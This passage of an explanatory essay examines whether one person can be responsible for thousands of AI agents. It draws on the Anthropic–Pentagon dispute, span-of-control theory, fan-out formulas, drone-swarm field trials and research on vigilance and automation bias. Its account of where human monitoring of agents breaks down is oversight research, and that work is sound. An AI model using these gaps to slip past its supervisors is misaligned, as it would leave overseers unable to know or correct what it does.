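# Span of control and human responsibility for large numbers of AI agents

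## The argument and where it comes from

Span of control is the number of subordinates, human or machine, that one person can effectively direct and supervise. Soldiers and management writers have argued about this number for a century, and most of their proposed figures fall between three and a dozen. An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and takes actions towards a goal without a human approving each one. Organisations can run thousands of agents, at speeds no supervisor can follow. Some people conclude that a human in charge of so many agents cannot be meaningfully responsible for what they do.

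Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, applied this worry to the military in a CBS News interview on 27 February 2026 (*Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*). He asked the interviewer to suppose an army of 10 million drones coordinated by one person or a small set of people. Human soldiers belong to a chain of accountability, he said, which assumes that a human uses common sense. With the drones, he thought it "easy to see that there are accountability issues".

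He concluded that people need to have a conversation about "who is holding the button and who can say no". He allowed that the United States might need such a fleet at some point because its adversaries would have one. He did not claim that whoever commanded the drones would escape blame, or say at what number of drones accountability breaks down.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

Amodei spoke as a party to a contract dispute. The Pentagon wanted access to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for "all lawful uses", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Anthropic objected to two of these uses, domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, by which Amodei meant weapons that fire without any human involvement. Hours before the interview, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a supply chain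 risk, a label that restricts military contractors from doing business with it. President Trump had also banned Anthropic from government agencies and given the Pentagon six months to phase out its products, according to Ma (2026) in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says ‘we are patriotic Americans’*.

The Pentagon told CBS that it had accepted both restrictions in principle, but Amodei replied that its draft contained qualifiers, such as "if the Pentagon deems it appropriate", that made the concession meaningless. In the litigation that followed, the Pentagon raised a different concern, that people might die if the model refused to cooperate during active operations. Amodei conceded in the interview that a private company and the Pentagon should not be settling such questions between themselves in the long run, and said that Congress should act.

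The case is still in court. Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged both decisions. In August a federal court in California ruled for the company on one of them, finding the designation invalid and an unconstitutional act of retaliation, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority held that the Secretary's finding only had to be reasonable and that the statute required no bad motive by the supplier. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026) reported that the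 government urged the judges on 18 November to refuse. Two days later, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case.

The rulings were about procurement law and free speech, so they do not settle whether one person can be responsible for 10 million drones. Amodei had a commercial and political stake in his answer, but the argument does not depend on him, and its main idea is much older than the dispute.

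### A limit on direct supervision

General Sir Ian Hamilton gave an early statement of the limit in *The Soul and Body of an Army* (1921). He thought the average human brain could effectively handle between three and six other brains. He wanted groups of about three near the top of an army, where each subordinate's job is large and complicated, and groups of about six near the bottom. Lyndall Urwick, a British management writer who had served as an army officer, later turned the observation into a rule that no superior can directly supervise more than five or at most six subordinates whose work interlocks.

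The management consultant V. A. Graicunas supplied the arithmetic in 1933 by counting three kinds of relationships that a manager with *n* subordinates might have to keep in mind. The manager deals with each subordinate singly, which gives *n* relationships. Each subordinate deals with each of the others, which gives *n*(*n* − 1) because Graicunas counted both directions. The manager also deals with subordinates in groups of two or more, which gives *n*(2^(*n*−1) − 1) because he counted each group once for every member who might lead it. The total is *n*(2^(*n*−1) + *n* − 1).

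| Subordinates | Manager with each one | Among subordinates | Manager with groups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 12 | 28 | 44 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 75 | 100 |
| 6 | 6 | 30 | 186 | 222 |
| 8 | 8 | 56 | 1,016 | 1,080 |
| 10 | 10 | 90 | 5,110 | 5,210 |

Adding a fifth subordinate more than doubles the total number of relationships, and so does adding a sixth. Leth (2026), in *How many direct reports is too many?*, a guide for managers, points out that this is a stylised model that isn't based on measurements. No manager experiences a thousand relationships. Leth still thinks the direction is right, because the load grows much faster than the number of direct reports.

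For Amodei's army, the formula gives a number about three million digits long, a sign that it isn't useful at that scale. Almost the whole total comes from groupings, and a grouping needs the manager's attention only if its members' work interlocks and the manager has to sort out the result. If ten million drones each surveyed their own square of ground, their commander would have ten million single relationships and practically no others. Drones that coordinate among themselves are a harder case, because the relationships exist but the machines handle them, and whether the commander has to understand them is one of the points in dispute.

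Herbert Simon, the political scientist who later won a Nobel prize in economics, attacked the idea of a fixed number in "The Proverbs of Administration" (1946). He argued that principles of administration, like proverbs, come in contradictory pairs. Managers should keep their spans narrow, but organisations should also keep the number of levels small. These aims conflict because giving every manager few subordinates adds levels, and a question that crosses departments must pass up through all of them before it reaches a superior both departments share. Simon observed that advocates of a narrow span had proposed three, five and eleven subordinates without explaining how they reached the figure. The right span depends on the work and on how much harm delay does.

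Later practice supports his view. Leth cites research by Neilson and Wulf, which found that the average chief executive's span roughly doubled, from about five direct reports in the mid-1980s to nearly ten two decades later. Leth attributes the change to budgets and the removal of management layers.

The argument about AI agents largely survives Simon's objection. It requires only that some limit exists, and the exact value doesn't matter because no plausible value is anywhere near ten million. The older literature does not, however, reach the same conclusion. Hamilton and Urwick inferred that a general with a million men needs officers between himself and the men, not that he is not responsible for anything they do.

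### The argument in numbered steps

Stated in full, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. A person is responsible for what an agent does only if that person has some knowledge of it and some influence over it.
2. One person's attention has a limit.
3. The actions of thousands or millions of agents exceed that limit.
4. Nothing else restores the missing knowledge and influence.
5. So the person in charge of the agents is responsible for their actions in name only.

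The conclusion follows if the premises hold. Hardly anyone disputes premise 2. Premise 1 is close to what philosophers and lawyers call meaningful human control, the requirement that people know enough about a system, and have enough influence over it, to be responsible for what it does. Its plausibility depends on what "some" means. If it means knowledge of each separate act, the premise is too strong, because no general or head of a large company has ever had such knowledge of subordinates, and most people hold them responsible anyway. The premise is more plausible if it means knowing what sort of thing the agents will do and being able to change or stop it, but someone might meet that condition without watching the agents at all. On this reading, the limit on attention doesn't establish the conclusion by itself, and the argument depends on premise 4.

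For direct supervision, premise 3 follows from simple arithmetic. A commander who gave each of 10 million drones one second of attention would need almost 116 days without sleep to get through them all once. It is harder to decide which actions to count. A drone adjusts its rotors many times a second, and nobody thinks its commander has to know about each adjustment. An agent that checks invoices may handle a thousand before it reaches one that requires a decision. The total number of actions is more than one person can attend to. Whether that is also true of the actions a responsible person needs to know about depends on the task and on how well somebody has sorted the important cases from the rest.

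Most of the disagreement is over premise 4. It claims that nothing can substitute for direct supervision, so a single working substitute would refute it. Candidates include limits that people set before deployment, sampling of the agents' work, intermediate supervisors like those in armies, and AI systems that monitor other AI systems. A substitute must give people actual knowledge of what the agents do and influence over it, so one that only produces a record with somebody's name on it would not refute the premise.

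The conclusion also applies only to the person at the top. The system's designers and the officials who decided to field it might still be responsible for what follows. And "in name only" is a claim about whether blame would be deserved. The person at the top could still lose in court, because a legislature can make someone pay for harm regardless of what they knew.

### Unreliable machines and concentrated power

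Two other worries are often raised alongside this one. The first is reliability, which Amodei treated separately. He told CBS that today's AI systems are "nowhere near reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons and might shoot a civilian or fire on their own side, and then raised oversight as a second question. A drone that mistakes a farmer for a soldier is a bad weapon even if its commander has only one. If engineers fixed that fault, someone commanding a million drones would still not know what any particular drone was doing.

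Reliability is relevant to premise 4. A commander with good evidence that the drones follow orders knows something about each one without looking at it. The worries about reliability and span of control are distinct, but progress on reliability would weaken the argument about span of control.

Amodei went straight from accountability to a second worry, about power, without separating the two. He said that "concentrating power that much doesn't work". But the two worries are nearly opposite. According to the argument about span of control, the commander has too little control over the drones to answer for them. People who fear concentrated power think he has too much, because obedient machines will carry out an order that some soldiers would have refused. If a dictator's 10 million drones did exactly as he wished, he would be entirely responsible for the result, but the danger of his having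 that much power would remain.

The problems of supervision and power also call for different remedies. Better command software helps one person direct more machines, which eases the problem of supervision but worsens the problem of power. Sharing command among several people disperses the power but can make it harder to settle who is responsible for what. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), a philosophical account of oversight, covers only cases with one person in charge for roughly this reason. According to the paper, its control arrangements would extend to several people without much trouble, but its analysis of responsibility would not.

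### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on automation describe people's roles by their relation to the "loop" in which a machine decides and acts. A human *in the loop* must approve each action before the machine takes it. A human *on the loop* can veto actions under way. A human *out of the loop* does neither once the system is running. *Supervisory control* is the broader activity of setting goals for automated systems, watching them and stepping in when needed, without operating them directly.

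Amodei's example is ambiguous under these terms. Anthropic refused use in weapons with the human out of the loop, but his imaginary army has a human coordinator, who might well hold a veto and so count as on the loop. Proponents of the span-of-control argument will reply that the distinction stops mattering at this scale, because a veto is little use to a coordinator who cannot see which actions to veto.

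As the number of agents grows, approving every action is the first human role to fail. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats it as impossible once agents carry out long chains of actions. It instead recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is, along with monitoring, batch review and help from other AI systems. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that agents are commercially valuable because they work autonomously, so oversight thorough enough to be effective can remove the reason for using them. An organisation could keep a human in the loop by running its agents slowly and in small numbers, but it would lose most of what makes agents attractive.

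### How far people take the claim

The argument is now also made outside the military. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that the speed and volume at which AI agents act exceed the span of control of the human who is legally responsible for them. They think this already strains accountability when one human oversees one agent, and becomes acute with many. On this view, the number of agents matters less than the number of actions and the time available to judge them. The consultancy Gartner makes a similar point about managers in *How Agentic AI Is Reshaping Manager Oversight*, tying their load to how many agents are operating and how autonomous those agents are.

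Blycha and colleagues trace the worry to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who in 1960 described machines that act so fast and irrevocably that their users lack the data to intervene before the action is complete. Wiener concluded that people had better be sure the purpose they put into such a machine is the one they really want. Blycha and colleagues draw a related lesson and propose a legal architecture in which the responsible person sets limits in advance and software applies them before each action. They therefore accept that nobody can watch all the agents but reject premise 4.

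*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) falls between the two positions. It argues that oversight built around human-paced escalation, in which an agent refers a decision to a human before acting, becomes saturated when agents run at machine speed. Yet it also calls for an identifiable party who is answerable for each agent's actions, as leaders are for the people in their teams. If the five-step argument is right, that party would probably be answerable only on paper. The paper proposes shifting oversight towards operational guardrails and controls that scale, so the value of having a responsible party depends on how well those controls work.

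Some recent work suggests managing agents may need less human attention than people assumed. *The Dot and the Swarm*, from One Useful Thing, is by a teacher of managers who had expected that people would have to design the organisation of agent teams much as they design companies. He now thinks he was wrong and that AI can learn to organise work too. *The New Science of Managing Agents* (Lattimer, Chong and colleagues, 2026) puts more weight on deliberate design, and takes its own design from research on human management. On 23 very hard mathematics problems, the same AI model solved 35 per cent when its agents worked independently, 57 per cent with a team of four and 78 per cent in an organisation that worked in phases. Both findings concern how well groups of agents perform. A group can get better at its task without the person in charge understanding any more about how it works, so neither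 finding yet refutes premise 4.

Tom Davenport, who has co-written a book on AI agents, makes the strictest claim. In *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, Davenport (2026) argues that agents need a human in the loop, and that this is possible only with a small group of them, "perhaps fewer than ten". He thinks no human or group of humans could keep track of what a larger number of agents are doing. He mentions a run in which OpenAI set about 10,000 agents to work, and he wants the law to forbid large swarms altogether. If he is right that adding human supervisors does not help, one obvious reply to premise 4 fails. But he offers little support for this claim, and armies are at least a prima facie counterexample.

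His number has the same weakness Simon found in the older ones, because it is an experienced observer's estimate. Others who work with agents give lower figures. Brian Elliott, a former technology executive who advises on the future of work, says he has learnt to run no more than two or three agents at once, although he has heard people say that engineers should be using ten (Clark, 2026, *Should bosses be paid less for managing AI bots?*). These figures also describe different jobs. Elliott directs agents in his own daily work, while Davenport means someone who tracks everything a group of agents does. Engineers have measured a related quantity for robots, called fan-out, which is the number of machines one operator can keep usefully at work at once. It depends heavily on how long each machine can work unattended.

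## How many machines one person can supervise

Cummings and Mitchell (2008) wrote in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* that it took several people to run one drone, and that engineers hoped to have one person run several. *GURU* (2026) cites a figure from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, that military uncrewed aircraft still had at least one operator each in 2019. In November 2021, however, a DARPA-funded team put one person in charge of more than 100 robots at once, some of them simulated.

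These numbers are compatible because the people were doing different jobs. How many machines a person can handle depends mostly on how often each one needs attention and for how long. Engineers have turned this into a formula for that number, which they call fan-out.

### The fan-out formula

Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out* (2004), proposed the simplest version:

fan-out = activity time ÷ interaction time

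Activity time is how long a robot keeps making effective progress after a command, before it finishes, gets stuck or receives a new command. Interaction time is how long an operator must attend to a robot before leaving it alone. If each command takes two minutes to work out and give, and keeps a robot busy for ten minutes, one operator can keep five robots busy.

Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, started instead from neglect time, which is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention from its operator. Their formula is

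fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

The ratio is the number of other robots the operator can attend to while the first one works unattended, and the 1 stands for that first robot.

The two formulas differ in how they count a robot that is receiving instructions. Olsen and Wood define activity time as neglect time plus any part of the interaction time during which the robot is also working. A car keeps moving while its driver steers, so its activity time is the neglect time plus the whole interaction time, and dividing that by the interaction time gives Crandall's formula. A factory robot stands idle while someone sets it up, so its activity time equals its neglect time. Olsen and Wood's fan-out is then one lower than Crandall's because they don't count the idle robot as working.

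If each robot can work alone for 20 minutes and then needs two minutes of attention, Crandall's formula gives 20 ÷ 2 + 1 = 11 robots. The operator sets the first robot going, spends two minutes on each of the other ten, and gets back to the first just as its 20 minutes run out. This schedule leaves no time for breaks or delays.

For the same operator to run 1,000 robots, each interaction would have to last about 1.2 seconds, or each robot would have to work alone for about 33 hours between two-minute interactions. If the operator ran the army of 10 million drones that Amodei imagined, each drone would have to work alone for 38 years between two-minute interactions.

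The formula therefore sets no fixed limit on how many machines one person can supervise. Fan-out rises as machines need less help, and it would be unlimited for a machine that never needed any. This matters for responsibility because a very large fan-out normally means that the person has very little to do with each machine.

Crandall and colleagues define neglect time as the expected time before a robot's performance drops below a threshold, which somebody has to choose. If a designer lowers the threshold, neglect time and fan-out both increase, although neither the robot nor the operator has improved. A fan-out figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the threshold.

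The formula assumes identical robots whose tasks don't depend on one another. For a mixed team, Crandall and colleagues check whether each robot can work alone long enough for the operator to attend to all the others. If one robot needs attention every five minutes and attending to the others takes six minutes in total, one operator can't supervise the team, even if the others could run alone for days.

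### Races with simulated robots

Olsen and Wood tested their formula with simulated robots in a maze. They first paid students to take part individually, but some collected the money without trying very hard. So they gathered eight people in a room and had them race for cash prizes. Each person had 18 robots, far more than the researchers thought anyone could use, and had to get a robot to touch each of ten targets in unexplored territory. The researchers took the average number of robots in motion as the fan-out.

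The robots came in three types. The simplest headed straight for the goal and stopped at the first obstacle. The second type bounced off obstacles and kept trying to get closer to the goal. The third could see a short distance ahead and plan a way around obstacles.

| Type of robot | Fan-out with obstacles on 35% of the maze | Fan-out with obstacles on 22% of the maze |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1.46 | 1.84 |
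| Bouncing | 2.94 | 3.36 |
| Planning | 5.11 | 9.09 |

In the easier maze, people kept nine planning robots moving but fewer than two simple ones. The operators and controls were of the same kind throughout, so the large differences come from the robots and the maze. This makes it hard to say in general how many machines one person can supervise.

The evidence for the formula is less direct. Nobody can time an interaction precisely, because most of it is thinking. Olsen and Wood instead estimated interaction time by dividing the measured activity time by the measured fan-out. If the formula was right, the estimate should be the same for all three types of robot, since their controls were identical. In the two tests above, the estimates were the same within statistical error. In a third test, with a smaller display that forced people to scroll around the maze, the estimate was noticeably higher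 for the simple robots than for the others. People could barely keep one simple robot moving, and they spent their time entering commands rather than planning. The poorer display also reduced fan-out for the planning robots from 5.11 to 3.97.

The fourth test varied the robots' speed. When bouncing robots went five times as fast, fan-out fell from 4.44 to 1.62. The faster robots were just as capable, but they reached obstacles sooner and so needed their operator more often. AI agents could have the same problem. If an agent becomes ten times faster and still gets stuck once per task, its supervisor has to deal with ten times as many problems an hour.

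People also left the robots alone for less time than the robots could have managed. Olsen and Wood had estimated neglect time by placing robots at random in the maze and timing how long they kept going, but these estimates were consistently too high. Videos of the sessions showed people stepping in early when they saw a robot heading for a dead end, and setting short, safe goals because they didn't trust the robots to solve small problems. The simulated robots never crashed, and Olsen and Wood expected people to trust real robots less.

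They also suspected that interaction time grows with the number of robots. They divided it into the time spent choosing which robot to attend to, remembering what that robot was doing, solving its problem and entering the command. With more robots, the operator has more to choose from and more situations to remember. The simple formula treats interaction time as fixed, so it is probably too optimistic for large numbers of robots.

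### Time spent waiting

A robot that needs help may not get it straight away. Cummings and Mitchell therefore added waiting time to the formula:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If neglect time is 20 minutes and interaction time is two, adding two minutes of waiting reduces fan-out from 20 ÷ 2 + 1 = 11 to 20 ÷ (2 + 2) + 1 = 6.

One cause of waiting is that several machines need help at once. This happens even when the operator could keep up on average, because machines don't need help at evenly spaced times. Suppose the 11 robots in the example have neglect and interaction times that vary randomly, with averages of 20 minutes and two minutes (exponentially distributed, as in the standard queueing model). Each robot would then wait a little over four minutes, on average, each time it needed help, and only about eight of the 11 would be working at any given moment.

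A machine may also wait because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell measured both kinds of waiting in an experiment with 12 people, nine of whom were serving officers or officer trainees. Each supervised four simulated aircraft on a mission against enemy air defences, in one session that required seven changes of plan and another that required 13. Each participant had one of four levels of computer help. At the lowest, they read the schedule from a table of text. At the highest, the software armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds, which put the human on the loop.

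Aircraft waited an average of 35 seconds when several needed help at once, and 264 seconds when the operator hadn't noticed the problem. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63 per cent of all waiting time in the easier session and 72 per cent in the harder one. Including the waits in the formula reduced the predicted fan-out by between 36 and 67 per cent, with the smallest reduction for the operators who had the most automation.

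The help offered at the second-highest level of automation backfired. The computer showed upcoming busy periods and recommended ways to avoid them, but people with this tool focused so much on perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the aircraft. Cummings and Mitchell concluded that these operators weren't effectively controlling even the four aircraft they had.

The study had only three people at each level of automation, so the exact percentages don't deserve much weight, and Cummings and Mitchell themselves warned against generalising from so few. Their formula is also deliberately cautious, because it counts the time a machine waits as time the operator spent on that machine, even though he may have been helping another one. The length of a queue also depends on how many machines are in use, so waits measured with four aircraft are weak evidence about waits with 40.

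The large share of unnoticed problems still matters for span of control, because an operator who hasn't noticed a problem lacks the knowledge that responsibility is supposed to require. An operator with a queue at least knows what is wrong and which machine is waiting. Operators often failed to notice problems even when they supervised only four machines.

Operators start to make mistakes long before they are busy every minute. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people who were busy more than 70 per cent of the time performed significantly worse. In one of these, *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, Cummings and Guerlain (2007) studied people redirecting 8, 12 or 16 missiles in flight. If the operator in the example stayed below 70 per cent, he would have about 15 minutes for the robots in each 22-minute cycle, enough for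 seven rather than 11. Seven is within the range that Cummings and Mitchell found in earlier simulations, where single operators controlled between one and 12 aircraft, depending on how automated the aircraft were.

Organisations can shorten the queues by pooling their operators. Suppose a company's driverless cars call a remote assistant when they get stuck, and the calls come at random, last a minute on average and keep each assistant busy 70 per cent of the time. If each assistant had their own set of cars, a stuck car would wait on average about two minutes and 20 seconds for an answer. If ten assistants shared one queue, with the same number of cars per assistant, the average wait would be about four seconds. But each call would go to whoever was free, so the assistant who answered would not have been following that car and would have to work out the situation from scratch.

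### Orders to a whole group

All these formulas assume that the operator deals with machines one at a time. Michael Lewis and his colleagues, who study how people control teams of robots, have pointed out that this isn't true of every command. They distinguish commands by how the operator's effort grows with the number of machines. If each robot searches its own area and needs its own instructions, twice as many robots means twice as much work. But ordering a group to search a building takes no more effort for 1,000 robots than for ten if the robots divide up the task themselves.

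Fan-out limits only the first kind of command. To the operator, a group that accepts a single order is one machine, with one neglect time and one interaction time. If each group can work unattended for 20 minutes and then needs two minutes of attention, then by the formula the operator can run 11 groups, whether each contains five robots or 5,000.

The operator's effort can also grow faster than the number of machines. If two robots have to push a box together, what each should do depends on what the other is doing, so the operator has to steer both at once or switch rapidly between them. This is the problem Graicunas described, and swarms avoid it only if the robots can coordinate among themselves.

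*Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018), a survey, supports the distinction. In one of the studies it covers, controlling the robots manually produced the highest workload. In others, people directed the swarm rather than its individual members, and neither the number of instructions nor the workload changed significantly with the size of the swarm. The survey adds that a swarm can overwhelm its operator by reporting too much, so the benefit also depends on what the swarm reports.

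An operator who commands robots as a group must still help the ones that get into trouble individually. Suppose that group orders take ten minutes of every hour, and that each robot needs one minute of individual help every 50 hours. That leaves 50 minutes an hour for individual help, enough for 2,500 robots. This is far more than 11, but the limit would fall to 250 if the robots got stuck ten times as often.

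### One commander and a hundred robots

The most direct field evidence about group commands comes from OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET), a DARPA programme that began in 2017. According to DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight*, the programme aimed to let small infantry units use large teams of air and ground robots in cities, through "swarm tactics" that turn a commander's intent into something the robots can carry out.

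Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, studied the people in command at the last of the programme's six field exercises, held in November 2021 in a mock town at Fort Campbell, an American army base. Their answer to the title's question was "Yes!" All three worked for organisations on the team that had built the swarm.

The commander sat in a building near the launch area, wearing a virtual-reality headset, and couldn't see the real robots. The headset showed the town as a model on a table, with the robots and their discoveries marked on it. Before each mission the team prepared a plan in phases. The commander could start a whole phase with one signal or order a new tactic, such as surveying a building or cordoning off an area. Unless the commander named particular robots, software picked suitable ones nearby, and each robot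 found its own route. Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* quotes Adams comparing the commander to a quarterback in American football, who selects a play and makes minor adjustments.

Two people took turns in command. Both had helped develop the system and used its controls for three to eight hours a week. The researchers collected data on 12 shifts of one to three and a half hours. Because of rain, four shifts took place in a hotel conference room, where all the robots were simulated. On the main days in the mock town, the commander had between 81 and 93 physical robots, and between 30 and 125 simulated ones that looked the same in the headset.

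To estimate workload, the researchers fitted the commander with a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, and a microphone that picked up how fast and loudly the commander spoke. A meter recorded noise in the room. Neural networks turned these readings into estimates of mental, physical, hearing and speech workload. The researchers combined these estimates with a figure for visual workload to produce a score from 0 to 100 every five seconds. They counted a score of 60 or more as overload.

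The commanders were overloaded in 377 of the 12,181 usable estimates, or about 3 per cent. The overload estimates came from eight of the 12 shifts. Neither commander ever scored 25 or less, which the researchers defined as underload.

The morning of 16 November was much harder than the overall figure suggests. A large party of official visitors came to watch, and the team wanted to get all 91 physical robots moving immediately and keep them busy. During the visit, which lasted about 35 minutes, the commander was overloaded in 70 of 432 estimates, about 16 per cent. Launching so many robots together caused congestion, and they blocked one another's paths. The commander would normally have waited for the robots to sort this out themselves, but with visitors watching, started to intervene early, building new orders by hand to free the blocked robots and send others out over the town. Choosing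 particular robots for an order was more work than letting the software choose.

The longest stretch of overload that morning lasted three minutes and 35 seconds, after the visitors had left. At the time, the commander was trying to work out how many robots were still active, how many the exercise's mock enemies had disabled, and how many needed new batteries. As Lewis's distinction would suggest, the commander could manage giving orders to many robots at once, but had difficulty dealing with robots that needed individual treatment and determining the swarm's state.

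The workload scores could be wrong in either direction. The commander on 16 November reported the highest possible level of stress shortly before the shift, and stress raises heart rate and breathing rate. The estimates of physical workload were sometimes very high for someone who was barely exerting themselves, which suggests that stress inflated them. The commanders also rated their own workload lower than the algorithm did. When the mission began that morning, the commander's ratings gave an overall workload of 32, while the algorithm estimated 54.

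The researchers couldn't measure visual workload because their eye tracker didn't fit under the headset. Instead, they used an average from a model of a different task, supervising a simulated aircraft in a laboratory. One of the two commanders considered vision the largest part of the job. The noise meter also failed for part of every shift. The 3 per cent figure is a reasonable sign that the commanders weren't overloaded most of the time, but its precision is misleading.

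The commanders also had help, so one commander per 100 robots does not mean one person per 100 robots. Other members of the team changed batteries, watched for safety hazards and ran the software that passed orders to the robots. Someone also had to walk through the launch area with a Bluetooth device to "revive" drones that the mock enemies had disabled. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes how an OFFSET team divided its human work into five roles. The swarm commander set objectives and adjusted the plan, while a separate swarm operator directly commanded the swarm. An engineer looked after the robots' health, and an operations officer and support staff worked in the field.

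Adams and colleagues report that the commanders completed their missions, sometimes in high winds and with unreliable communications. Both commanders were experts who had helped to build the system. Their results are good evidence that someone with that background can supervise well over the usual dozen or so machines by giving orders to groups, but much weaker evidence of how an ordinary soldier would do after a few weeks of training.

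The exercise also left out the hardest part of a commander's job, deciding whether someone is a fighter or a civilian, because the robots identified objects by reading printed tags, similar to QR codes, that marked some as hostile and others as non-combatants. Such decisions would take much longer than freeing a blocked drone, and in combat a swarm's commander might face many of them at once.

### From robots to AI agents

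The formula helps to explain why the people quoted earlier who manage AI agents gave small numbers. If Brian Elliott can keep three agents usefully busy, each one runs alone for about twice as long as he spends on it. Davenport's limit of ten would require agents to run alone for nine times as long as their supervisor spends on each. The two numbers could reflect different tasks or different amounts of checking, so Elliott and Davenport don't necessarily disagree about human ability.

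An operator can see when a robot has reached the far side of a maze, but somebody may have to read an AI agent's report or program change before relying on it. This checking is part of interaction time, and a longer run produces more to check.

Suppose giving an agent its task takes five minutes, and checking an hour of its work takes six. If the agent runs for an hour, the interaction time is 11 minutes and fan-out is 60 ÷ 11 + 1, or a little over six. If it runs for ten hours, checking takes an hour, and fan-out is a little over ten. Fan-out never gets above 11, however long the agent runs alone.

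If checking takes a fixed fraction *s* of the agent's working time, fan-out can't exceed (1 ÷ *s*) + 1. More autonomy could raise fan-out indefinitely for robots, but not for agents whose work somebody checks in full, because the checking grows with the work. To raise this limit, the supervisor has to check faster or check less of the work. Faster agents lower the limit, because an agent that does ten hours' work in one hour still leaves ten hours' work to check.

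Group commands don't remove the limit on how many agents one person can supervise. A single instruction can start 1,000 agents, but the person still has 1,000 reports to read. They could ask for one summary instead, which would take only a few minutes to read. Whether they then know what the agents did depends on how good the summary is and whether automation bias leads them to accept it too readily.

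### Keeping machines busy and understanding them

Olsen and Wood were interested in fan-out because it measures how far automation extends a person's attention. Counting the machines at work makes sense for that purpose. In their races, a robot counted as active if it was moving, so someone with nine robots moving had a fan-out of nine, whether or not they could have explained the robots' movements.

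Workload scores have a similar limitation. A commander with a comfortable score might understand well what the swarm is doing, or might have stopped paying attention to most of it, and the chest strap would give much the same reading either way. Better autonomy and software reduce workload partly by showing the operator fewer details, possibly leaving out some that a responsible person ought to know.

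A low fan-out does not prove that nobody could be responsible for a larger number of machines. An operator who can't keep 1,000 robots busy may still know what he has sent them to do and be able to stop them all with one command. In that case, his low fan-out means that he is using the robots inefficiently, not that he has lost control of them.

Researchers could test responsibility more directly by planting a few wrong actions among many right ones and counting how many the operator stopped in time. They could also pick actions at random afterwards and ask the operator to explain them. Cummings and Mitchell came closest to the first test when they timed how long operators took to notice that an aircraft needed help. Their operators had only four aircraft to watch, but took more than four minutes on average.

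## How human judgement changes as decisions multiply

Cummings and Mitchell's operators missed problems while they were busy with other aircraft, but a supervisor who has time for every decision can miss problems too. A human in the loop can be on record as approving every action, but the approvals give that person knowledge and influence only if they respond differently to bad actions than to good ones. Psychologists have studied why people miss problems since the 1940s, mostly in radar operators, pilots and radiologists. Data on people who supervise software agents now suggests that they fail in similar ways.

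### Long watches, rare faults and trusted machines

During the Second World War, Britain's air force wanted to know how long a radar operator could search for submarines before his performance suffered. The psychologist Norman Mackworth devised a test, which he described in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). For two hours, people watched a pointer move round a blank dial, one small step a second. They had to press a key whenever it made a double step, which happened about 24 times an hour. Anyone paying attention could see a double step, yet people missed about 15 per cent of them in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each half-hour after that. People who rested for half an hour between half-hour watches kept up their early performance, but this schedule doubles the number of people an organisation needs.

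Faults are also harder to catch when they are rare. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) reports a test of this in a hospital's breast-screening service. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 50 scans with cancer and 50 without into the radiologists' normal work, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 scans in a separate session, where half the scans showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the cancers in normal work and 12 per cent in the later session. They presumably knew that the later session was a study, which may account for some of the improvement.

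The rest of the difference could arise even if readers are careful. Suppose a faint mark is ten times as common in scans with cancer as in scans without. If half of all scans show cancer, a scan with the mark has a 91 per cent chance of showing cancer. If only one scan in 1,000 shows cancer, the chance is about 1 per cent. A sensible reader will therefore dismiss more of the doubtful marks when cancer is rare, and some of those marks will be cancers.

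The same reasoning applies to AI agents. If an agent's error rate falls from one action in ten to one in 1,000, far fewer errors will get past the reviewer in total. But the reviewer will probably catch a smaller share of the errors that remain, and an approval will be weaker evidence that anybody judged the action.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, adds to both problems. In their research review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) found that people miss problems the machine fails to flag and follow its advice when it is wrong. People monitor a machine less well when other tasks compete for their attention. The bias affects experts as well as novices, and neither training nor instructions reliably prevent it.

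A newer study, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023), measured how much experience helps. It asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 breast scans with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system, and some of the suggestions were wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct grade about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent. Experience made the radiologists much harder to mislead, but even the most experienced misgraded more than half of the scans with wrong suggestions.

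Someone who approves an agent's requests all afternoon is exposed to all of this at once, because the session is long, dangerous requests are rare, and the agent is usually right.

### Approving what agents do

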